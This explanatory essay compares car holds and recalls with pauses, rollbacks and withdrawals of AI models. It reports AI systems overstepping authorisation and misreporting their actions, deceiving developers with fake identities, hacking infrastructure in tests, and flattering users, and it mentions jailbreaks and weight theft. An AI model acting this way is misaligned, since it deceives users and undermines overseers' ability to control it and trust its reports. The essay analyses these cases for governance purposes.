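A hold usually begins when someone finds a fault in a few vehicles and can't yet tell how many others have it. For example, a supplier may admit to shipping a bad batch of parts, or an inspector may notice a screen going blank. The carmaker's quality managers then block the suspect vehicles in the shipping system by identification number, and workers park them near the plant. If dealers already have some, the company sends them a stop-sale order. In the United States, no official has to approve any of this, and the fault doesn't have to be dangerous.

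While the vehicles are held, engineers look for the cause. Once they know which part is bad and when the factory fitted it, they can release the unaffected vehicles and repair the rest. Good records make this much quicker, because a company that knows which battery went into which truck doesn't have to open every truck.

The biggest cost of holding finished products is usually the money tied up in unsold stock. A company holding 50,000 trucks worth $50,000 each has $2.5 billion tied up, and at 7% annual interest it pays about $15 million a month. It also pays for storage and inspection, and loses some buyers who won't wait. Repairing the same trucks after delivery generally costs more, and some owners never bring them in.

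A stop-sale order is only a company instruction, but federal law backs it up when there is a recall. Once a carmaker has notified a dealer of a safety defect in a new vehicle, the dealer may offer the vehicle for sale but may not deliver it to a buyer until it is repaired. The maker must either buy the vehicle back or supply the parts to repair it, and either way must pay the dealer at least 1% of the price for each month of delay. The ban doesn't cover used cars.

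### Holds at Ford and General Motors

On February 4, 2023, an electric Ford F-150 Lightning caught fire in a holding lot in Dearborn, Michigan, during a check before delivery. The fire spread to two other trucks. Ford stopped building and shipping the model, traced the fire to faulty battery cells from its supplier, SK On, and restarted production on March 13. Ford had let dealers keep selling the Lightnings they already had because it did not think those were affected. It then recalled 18 trucks with suspect cells that it had already shipped.

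On December 22, 2023, General Motors told dealers to stop selling the electric Chevrolet Blazer, after journalists testing the car reported blank screens and failed charging sessions. GM attributed the faults to software and did not consider them a safety problem. It had sold fewer than 500 of the cars by then. Sales resumed 11 weeks later, on March 8, 2024, with new software and a lower price.

In early 2024 Ford held back new trucks again. It stopped shipping the 2024 Lightning on February 9 over a quality problem it did not describe, and resumed in April. It also put its new petrol F-150s through extra checks before shipping them, after two years in which it had issued more American recalls than any other carmaker. In April it cleared about 144,000 F-150 and Ranger pickups for shipping. The checks on the petrol trucks were more like a planned waiting period than an emergency stop, since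 Ford was looking for faults it did not yet know about.

A hold can also last until the manufacturer has a fix for the defect. In June 2025 Ford told dealers to stop delivering the Mustang Mach-E, an electric car, and recalled 197,432 vehicles. If a battery ran low, the doors could stay locked after the driver got out, which could trap a child in the back. The software fix was not ready, so dealers had to hold unsold cars until it was, and owners had to wait for it too.

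### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI tried something like a hold in February 2019, when it announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had built and published their own copy. OpenAI had held back the full model to see what people would do with the smaller versions, not to repair a fault.

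OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was much more like what Ford does. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but on September 28, after a Wall Street Journal report, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Doing worse on both is more serious than doing worse on only one, because a user who gets a false report has little chance of noticing that the model overstepped.

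Scientists who commented that week mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found the debate odd because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI had told the public only that the new model was worse than the old one, without giving a failure rate as an engineer could for a brake.

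The older model, GPT-6 Astra, was still on sale and had problems of its own. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI reported that it had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, such as inventing fake identities to deceive software developers, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites this as a reminder that models already released carry risks too. The result is harder to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Still, a carmaker that held back next year's truck because its brakes were worse than this year's would want to be sure that this year's brakes were good enough.

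OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. It had said in September that later versions of GPT-6 would use the same base model as 6.1 while it worked on the failings. Ford could identify the bad battery cells and show that it had replaced them, but a developer that retrains a model changes many parameters at once and has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the fault is gone. Fazl Barez of Oxford, another scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the cause untouched, and he wanted evidence that any improvement held up outside those tests.

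Jackson credits OpenAI for choosing a delay that hurt the company. The decision came the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He still thinks it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one deciding. Rivals might take advantage of the delay, and companies further behind have strong reasons to ignore similar warnings about their own models.

### Anthropic's pauses

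Anthropic's holds in 2026 mostly affected stages before delivery. In late July it reported two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause.

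On November 30, Amodei described three further steps. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also delayed pretraining its next model, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims of the delay were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Finally, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

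Amodei called a six-week wait "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much such a wait would delay dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate, given in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), is two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The estimated delay is short because only the training run waits. Researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run starts with better ones.

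The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic's rule applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm the group's estimates, which Lifland stresses are very uncertain.

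The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will come before a critical point, so waits of 14 days each would add up to 84 days.

These calculations are a fair reply to anyone who presents the pauses as a slowdown, but they are a poor measure of whether the six weeks were useful. Ford stopped for five weeks in 2023 to fix batteries, and nobody judges that stop by how much it postponed the next generation of trucks. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. However, it is much harder for an outsider to judge how well that work went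 than how long it took.

### What a held model can still do

The Lightning fire showed that even a parked truck can do damage, but the damage was limited to three trucks in Ford's own lot. A held AI model, by contrast, is usually running. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents that hacked Hugging Face also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their hacking ability. This is a reasonable way to find out how dangerous a model is, but the model may be more dangerous during the test than after release.

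Employees also use unreleased models for their work. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that the two companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some of the people involved want to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently, while others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

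Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to make a rough comparison between the best model available to most Anthropic employees and the best one available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal model was ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index, partly because export controls kept Fable off the market for some weeks. According to a leaked investor's letter, quoted at second hand in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Anthropic's own use is about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If that is even roughly right, a hold on sales leaves a large and growing share of use unaffected.

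Theft also poses a different risk for a stored AI model than for a stored truck. A thief who takes a truck from a holding lot gets only that truck, and the owner soon notices. Copying a model's weights gives the thief a complete working model without the filters and monitors on the company's servers, while the company still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. A longer hold gives thieves more time to try.

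Unlike a held truck, a held model can also help build its successor and may pass on its faults. Jain seemed to have this sort of problem in mind when she said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for each stage. During research, the company confines models to isolated test environments. Once employees use them, it tests their alignment and watches them closely. When customers get them, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

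### Patel's waiting period

Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the idea, but his *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) proposes starting the wait at public release, so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they liked to prepare the release, and could train the public version to refuse advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it for that.

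His main argument is that a company that doesn't trust its monitors to catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon has no reason to trust them to catch the same model tampering with its successor's training data. He compares current practice to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if nobody intervenes, because preparing a release takes a lot of work that doesn't help research, and a company that expects to reach superintelligence first has less and less reason to care about this year's subscriptions. A rule like his would let the public and governments see what the companies have.

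Patel claims that any problem a company must solve before releasing a model publicly is one it must also solve before letting the model build its successor. This is doubtful for misuse. A perfectly obedient model can still help a terrorist who asks cleverly enough, and a company can deal with that internally by limiting who can use the model. A public release exposes the model to millions of strangers, and the rule would require that exposure before the company could use the model itself.

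Ninety days without incident would also be weaker evidence than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia, who found most of the essay convincing, doubts this part. Customers mostly ask for help with letters, spreadsheets and code, which gives a model few chances to sabotage another model's training. A model that behaves well with customers might behave differently in a laboratory, just as a car that runs well in city traffic may have a fault that appears only at high speed.

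Under Patel's rule, a company would also lose more by holding a model back. With the rule in place, the waiting period before OpenAI could use its new model for research could not have begun during the seven weeks between the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its replacement. Patel intends this to give companies a reason to solve their safety problems, but it also gives them a stronger reason to decide that the problems are solved. In the earlier formula for choosing a release date, each week of waiting would bring a larger loss, so the company's best release date would be earlier.

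Whether a held model should be allowed to do research probably depends on why the company is holding it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions, and a model with those faults is a bad choice to work on its successor. Patel's argument is strongest in this case. Anthropic stopped general releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and that risk comes mainly from people outside the company. A law could stop companies from using models that fail alignment tests for research, without forcing them to release models that would be dangerous if misused.

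### Who decides that a hold is over

A carmaker can end a voluntary hold whenever it likes. But if the hold is part of a recall, the carmaker has to tell the federal regulator the defect, the number of vehicles affected and the planned repair, and the regulator publishes this information. Anyone can then buy a repaired car and test it.

Aircraft makers have less freedom. Boeing stopped delivering its 787 airliner for most of the period from late 2020 to August 2022, after finding that some gaps between fuselage sections were slightly too wide. About 120 finished aircraft went undelivered, and Boeing estimated the extra production costs at about $2 billion. Boeing could not resume deliveries until the FAA accepted its plan for inspecting and repairing the aircraft. The FAA also had its own inspectors approve each aircraft, a job it had previously let Boeing's employees do.

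AI companies write their own criteria. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Most of the policies use thresholds. In its policy, for example, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm until the company had "sufficiently minimized" that risk. An internal group approved the analysis of what those harms might be. In that version, OpenAI tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions doesn't obviously fit any of them, so it is hard to tell from the policy which standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, or what GPT-6.2 Astra had to do to meet it.

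A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that ended a hold in breach of its own published conditions could therefore face a penalty. But unlike a carmaker, the company writes the conditions itself, and a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" would be hard to enforce in court.

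Outside assessors are starting to get more access to AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, a procedure for disputes and rules on what the assessors may publish. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Embedded assessors could check whether a company had stopped using a held model in research, which nobody can see from outside, but they could not prevent the company from ending the hold.

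Amodei now wants the government to have that power over training and internal use as well as releases, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland and his colleagues agree that it should have this power, but they expect disputed judgement calls under any process because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. A company that announces a hold could make its decision easier to dispute usefully by publishing which tests the model failed and what result would end the hold. It could then let an outside group run new versions of those tests that the developers had never seen. This would also partly address Barez's objection, because a model that had only learned to pass the old tests would be more likely to fail the new ones.

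## Recalling a product that is already in use

Once customers have a faulty product, its maker has to recall it to protect them, because stopping deliveries is no longer enough. American law sets out how carmakers must do this. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes do the equivalent in a day.

### How an American car recall works

Some recalls begin with the maker's own tests and others with complaints from drivers. Anyone can report a suspected fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its staff compare the number and severity of complaints with how many of the vehicles the maker built and how long they have been on the road. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for car owners.

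Complaints to the regulator miss many faults, because most drivers just take a faulty car to a dealer. In 2000 Congress learned that Ford had been replacing failing Firestone tyres in other countries before American regulators knew of the problem. It responded with a law requiring early-warning reports, which NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put into effect. Carmakers must now regularly send the agency data on warranty claims, complaints, and deaths and injuries that people blame on their vehicles, even if nobody has decided that there is a defect.

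If NHTSA sees a pattern, it opens an investigation and asks the maker for its records. The investigation usually takes up to a year. When investigators believe they have found a safety defect, a panel from across the agency reviews their case. If the panel agrees, the agency asks the maker for a recall, and it can order one if the maker refuses. The maker can challenge the order in federal court, where NHTSA has to prove that the defect exists and affects safety.

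NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, of which manufacturers began 789 without the agency's influence. But the 102 recalls that NHTSA did influence covered 14.8 million vehicles, about half of the year's total, so the regulator matters most for large recalls.

A carmaker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. It then has 60 days to write to the owners, whose names it gets from state registration records, and it must offer a free repair, a replacement or a refund. If no repair is ready, it sends a warning first and a second letter later. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) adds that the carmaker must file quarterly reports for two years, and then annual reports for three more, on how many vehicles it has repaired.

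### Why General Motors waited

The five working days start when the maker decides that a defect affects safety. *FMVSR INTERPRETATION* (Carter, 1971) is NHTSA's reply to International Harvester, a truck maker that had asked for 15 days instead. The limit is still five, but when the period starts matters more than its length, because a company that has not made up its mind can say it has nothing to report. Courts have held that a maker cannot escape its duty by refusing to reach a conclusion, but the regulator then has to find out what the company knew and when.

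General Motors took more than a decade to conclude that one of its ignition switches had a safety defect. The switch, used in small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, turned too easily. A heavy key ring could pull it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and the power steering and stopped the airbags from inflating. GM discovered the problem in 2001, a year before the switch went into production, according to Gardner Web's *GM to Pay $900 Million to Settle Criminal Probe into Ignition Switch*.

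Drivers of the new cars soon complained of stalling. In 2005 GM rejected a better switch that would have cost about 90 cents more per car. It told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. The next year an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so investigators later struggled to understand why only the older cars were failing. GM began its recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars.

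Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, found that employees had treated stalling as a matter of customer convenience. Some saw no urgency because they did not realise that the airbags lost power when the switch moved. NHTSA also missed the problem, and decided in 2007 not to investigate airbag failures in the same cars. At a press conference on GM's penalty, the agency's acting head blamed the company's decision-making, structure and process (Friedman (2014), in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*).

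According to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, GM later admitted that from the spring of 2012 until about February 2014 it failed to disclose a "potentially lethal safety defect". Confusion therefore does not explain the last two years.

Fortune (2015) reported that GM originally said it knew of 13 deaths. A compensation fund GM set up accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million (Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015)). The fund's decisions were not court findings, but it was selective, rejecting more than 90% of the 4,343 claims it received.

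NHTSA (2014) fined GM $35 million for the late report, the most the law then allowed. GM's revenue that year was about $156 billion, or roughly $35 million every two hours. Congress tripled the maximum in 2015. In the criminal case, GM agreed to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2015). But a manager may still have a reason to delay a recall, because it costs the company money immediately and the manager may have left by the time the company is penalized.

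### Why recalls miss so many cars

Even a prompt recall leaves many cars unrepaired. NHTSA found that 61% of the vehicles the major makers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had received the remedy by the fifth quarterly report. The rate was 84% in recent recalls where the oldest vehicle was no more than three years old. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing, whereas older ones change hands and their owners tend to use independent garages. Makers fixed roughly 80% of the vehicles when a repair was available within 60 days, but about 50% when it took more than a year to become available.

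Figures from Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services, suggest that the share of recalled cars that have been repaired rises over time but eventually stalls between 75% and 87% (Digital Dealer, *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs*, 2026).

The recall of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata was difficult for several reasons. The inflators contained a propellant that deteriorated over years of heat and humidity, which could make them explode in a crash and spray metal at the driver. Nineteen vehicle manufacturers had to replace about 67 million inflators in the United States, many in old cars, and there were not enough parts. Some cars received new inflators of the same type as a temporary repair and needed another replacement later.

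NHTSA had to ration the parts, giving priority to the oldest cars and the hottest, most humid regions. By January 2021 manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million inflators, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Dealership Guy, a news site for car dealers, reports that 4.8 million vehicles still have the old inflators twelve years after the main recall began. It also reports that exploding inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and injured 400.

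Carmakers had tried hard to reach the owners of cars with recalled airbag inflators. Chrysler's parent company has replaced more than 6.6 million inflators, but about 225,000 of its vehicles remain unrepaired. In February 2026, NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* told the owners of those vehicles to stop driving them, but this was only advice, unlike the order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

Cars are still among the easier products to recall. According to NHTSA, manufacturers repair a larger share of recalled vehicles than of recalled tyres or child seats, mainly because states register vehicle owners.

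### Recalls by software update

A carmaker can now repair some faults remotely by sending new software over a mobile or home internet connection. NHTSA counted about 4.4 million vehicles in 2025 recalls that carmakers remedied at least partly this way. Such a repair still legally counts as a recall, and the carmaker must still report the defect and notify owners.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, after a two-year NHTSA investigation of crashes involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The remedy was an update with more warnings to make drivers pay attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was good enough and listed 20 crashes of cars that had already received it.

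In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo had a further advantage because it operates the cars itself. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by the time it filed the recall, which no maker sending letters to private owners could match. However, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars kept passing its buses illegally. Both companies could get new software to their cars, but neither could be sure that it had removed the fault.

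China's largest car recall also relied partly on software. On August 21, 2026, Tesla and eight other makers said they would recall about 4.3 million vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China* (2026). They are recalling the vehicles because passengers or rescuers might be unable to find the mechanical release needed to open the doors if the electrical system fails in a crash. Tesla accounts for 2.98 million of the vehicles, Xiaomi for about 390,000, Leapmotor for 371,000 and Xpeng for 264,000.

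The makers will put labels on the door releases, and most will also send a software update. Tesla's update will lower the windows automatically after a collision. It is cheap and quick, but presumably works only if the windows still have power. Neither the label nor the update makes a hidden release easier to reach in a burning car. China will ban concealed door handles from 2027, but a software update cannot replace the handles on cars already on its roads.

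### The GPT-4o rollback

AI companies that sell access to a model over the internet are in much the same position as Waymo. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. Users posted examples online. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

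The company fixed the problem for every user about four days after release, without needing anyone's cooperation. It could do this because it already had an older version that it knew was better, whereas most carmakers have to design and manufacture a repair.

OpenAI had missed a warning before the release. In an account published on May 2, it said that its automated tests and a small user trial had given good results, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. GM made a similar mistake when it classified stalling as a matter of customer convenience. A model's manner can seem like a matter of taste until the model encourages someone who is in danger. OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster than GM did, and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block future launches.

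A carmaker would also have had to report the defect to a regulator and write to each owner. OpenAI published its explanation voluntarily, and nobody had to find the users who might have acted on the model's bad advice. Restoring the old version did not undo the advice already given. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a four-day fault could affect many people. If a model handles a billion conversations a day and a fault causes serious harm in one in a million of them, the fault harms 4,000 people in four days.

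### The forced withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had been available to the public for three days. On June 12, the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

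CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer with such checks could have kept serving Americans.

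The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, not product-safety law, so it did not have to show that the models were defective. Export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The department's decision was also much harder to challenge than one by NHTSA would have been, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review.

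The government has not publicly shown a defect either. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, and that officials had described only a narrow *jailbreak*, a way round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It objected that such a finding should not be a reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

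That is one side's account, and nobody else has been able to examine the evidence. Anthropic's comparison with other models is relevant, because if they can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable removed little danger. But it is not a complete defence. Other carmakers had door releases similar to Tesla's, but China's regulator did not excuse Tesla on those grounds, and nine companies had to recall their cars. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the government should have acted against every model with the same weakness.

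It is also unclear what repair ended the withdrawal. In a letter dated June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the models no longer needed an export licence (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

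Anthropic had been able to partly restore Mythos days earlier, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It restored Fable on July 1 through its own platforms, including its programming tool Claude Code (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

Customers lost Fable for 19 days. *Ship It, Then Apologize* (Shah, 2026) describes how companies that had already built products on it had to find a replacement within days. Some people who had subscribed through an app store had trouble getting refunds. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, but Shah complains that "Nobody asked the users." The owner of a recalled car can ignore the letter and keep the car, which lowers the recall's completion rate, but an AI company's customers can't keep using a model it has withdrawn. The losses would have been much greater if Fable had been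 on sale for a year and hospitals or banks had come to rely on it.

### Measures short of a shutdown

A company can often reduce the danger from a model without withdrawing it altogether. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of measure that a developer can combine:

- It can restrict users, by blocking suspected abusers or by allowing only customers it has vetted.
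- It can limit how often people use the model, for example with a cap on requests per hour.
- It can remove or weaken a capability, or filter out dangerous answers such as the genetic sequence of a virus.
- It can forbid certain uses, or stop the model from browsing the web or operating other software.
- It can shut the model down, temporarily or for good.

In one hypothetical case, a company raises the limit on how many requests customers can make each hour. The change unexpectedly makes the model much better at working alone, and people use it to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services and other critical customers, which stops most of the abuse without cutting off a hospital. To do this, the company must have approved a list of critical customers before the emergency.

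In February 2024, after Gemini's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, Google stopped the model from generating pictures of people but left the rest running. Shah notes that the repair took months.

Partial measures work best when the company knows who or what is causing the harm. A filter for viral sequences won't stop a model from deceiving users in ordinary conversation, and blocking one attacker helps little if the method is already public. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need continuous logging and monitoring, and should set in advance the thresholds at which they will act. A company that has agreed what would trigger a restriction will find it harder to delay the decision as GM did.

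Competition gives companies a reason to delay a recall. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break customers' products and drive those customers to a rival, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They contrast such shutdowns with early withdrawals like that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Microsoft pulled it after 16 hours, before anyone depended on it. They advise developers to state in contracts with business customers that access may be restricted, and to help critical customers arrange a fallback, such as a less capable model or human staff.

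Some users depend on a model emotionally. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many of them protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Chatbot users may oppose a recall, as drivers rarely do, because they like the trait that worries the company.

NHTSA found that carmakers had a final remedy within 60 days in 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025, and took more than a year in only 1%. AI developers cannot expect the same for jailbreaks. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to them does not currently appear possible for any company, so each new jailbreak method may need another filter. Going back to an older model doesn't help if that model has the same weakness. The developer then has to decide whether to keep selling a model that it can only partly repair.

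### Who must report an AI incident

California's SB 53 is one of two laws that now require AI companies to report some incidents, as carmakers must. It took effect in January 2026 and gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

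The definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is physically injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

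SB 53 mainly requires developers to report disasters and near-disasters. GPT-4o's flattery would almost certainly not have qualified. The Hugging Face hack probably would not have either, since it caused no known injuries and began in a test. Under the theft provision, developers don't have to report a stolen model until it has hurt somebody, by which time the thief may have had it for months. Carmakers' early-warning reports are useful because they also cover small signs of trouble.

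The European Union's AI Act casts a wider net. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These include a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice that goes with the Act sets deadlines for a first report:

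| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious security breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. This is better than waiting for a decision that the product is defective, though a company can still be slow to connect an incident to its model. NHTSA can look for patterns in complaints about cars because drivers know which car stalled, but people harmed by an AI model may not know which model it was, or that one was involved.

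The laws also differ in what officials can do in response to a report. SB 53 gives nobody the power to recall a model, but the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before using the power, it can discuss the problem with the developer and make any promise to fix it binding.

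The Commission's power comes closer to NHTSA's than the June export-control order did. The Commission must follow a published procedure, and the developer can challenge its decision in the EU's courts. But nobody has tested the power yet, and the Act's definition of a recall fits some models better than others. It defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company that runs the model itself can do that from its own offices.

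### Open and stolen weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to recall it, even if it deletes its own copy and asks websites to remove theirs. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted a popular image-generating model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. Users soon put copies back on the same site. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because most of the restrictions they describe would be unenforceable.

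The developer of a faulty open model can publish a safer version, and many people would switch to it. A lot of them use open models through cloud companies, which can replace the faulty version much as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. A recall might therefore reach most of the model's ordinary users.

If the danger is misuse, a recall of an AI model would miss the people who matter most. Owners of cars with Takata airbags have good reason to want them replaced, and those who don't act are usually put off by the inconvenience or missed the letter because it went to an old address. Someone using a model to plan an attack wants to keep the dangerous version, and can also remove the safeguards from a safer one. In 2023 researchers reported stripping the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

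Completion rates are a poor measure of a recall's success for a fault such as a model's ability to help design a biological weapon. Replacing 99% of the copies might prevent almost none of the harm, because one determined user needs only one copy. With faulty airbags, the same completion rate prevents about 99% of the deaths they would have caused, if the unrepaired cars are no more dangerous than the others were before repair.

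Theft can put a closed model in the same position. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading. A company whose weights have been stolen can still shut down its own service, but this cuts off paying customers without removing the thief's copy.

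A leaked model can force a company to withdraw a different one. O'Brien and colleagues imagine attackers using a leaked model to learn how to defeat the filters on a rival company's more capable model. The rival shuts its model down, studies the leaked one and trains its filters against it before restoring service. But the leaked model stays in circulation, and attackers can use it again on the new filters.

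## How product liability makes early release costly

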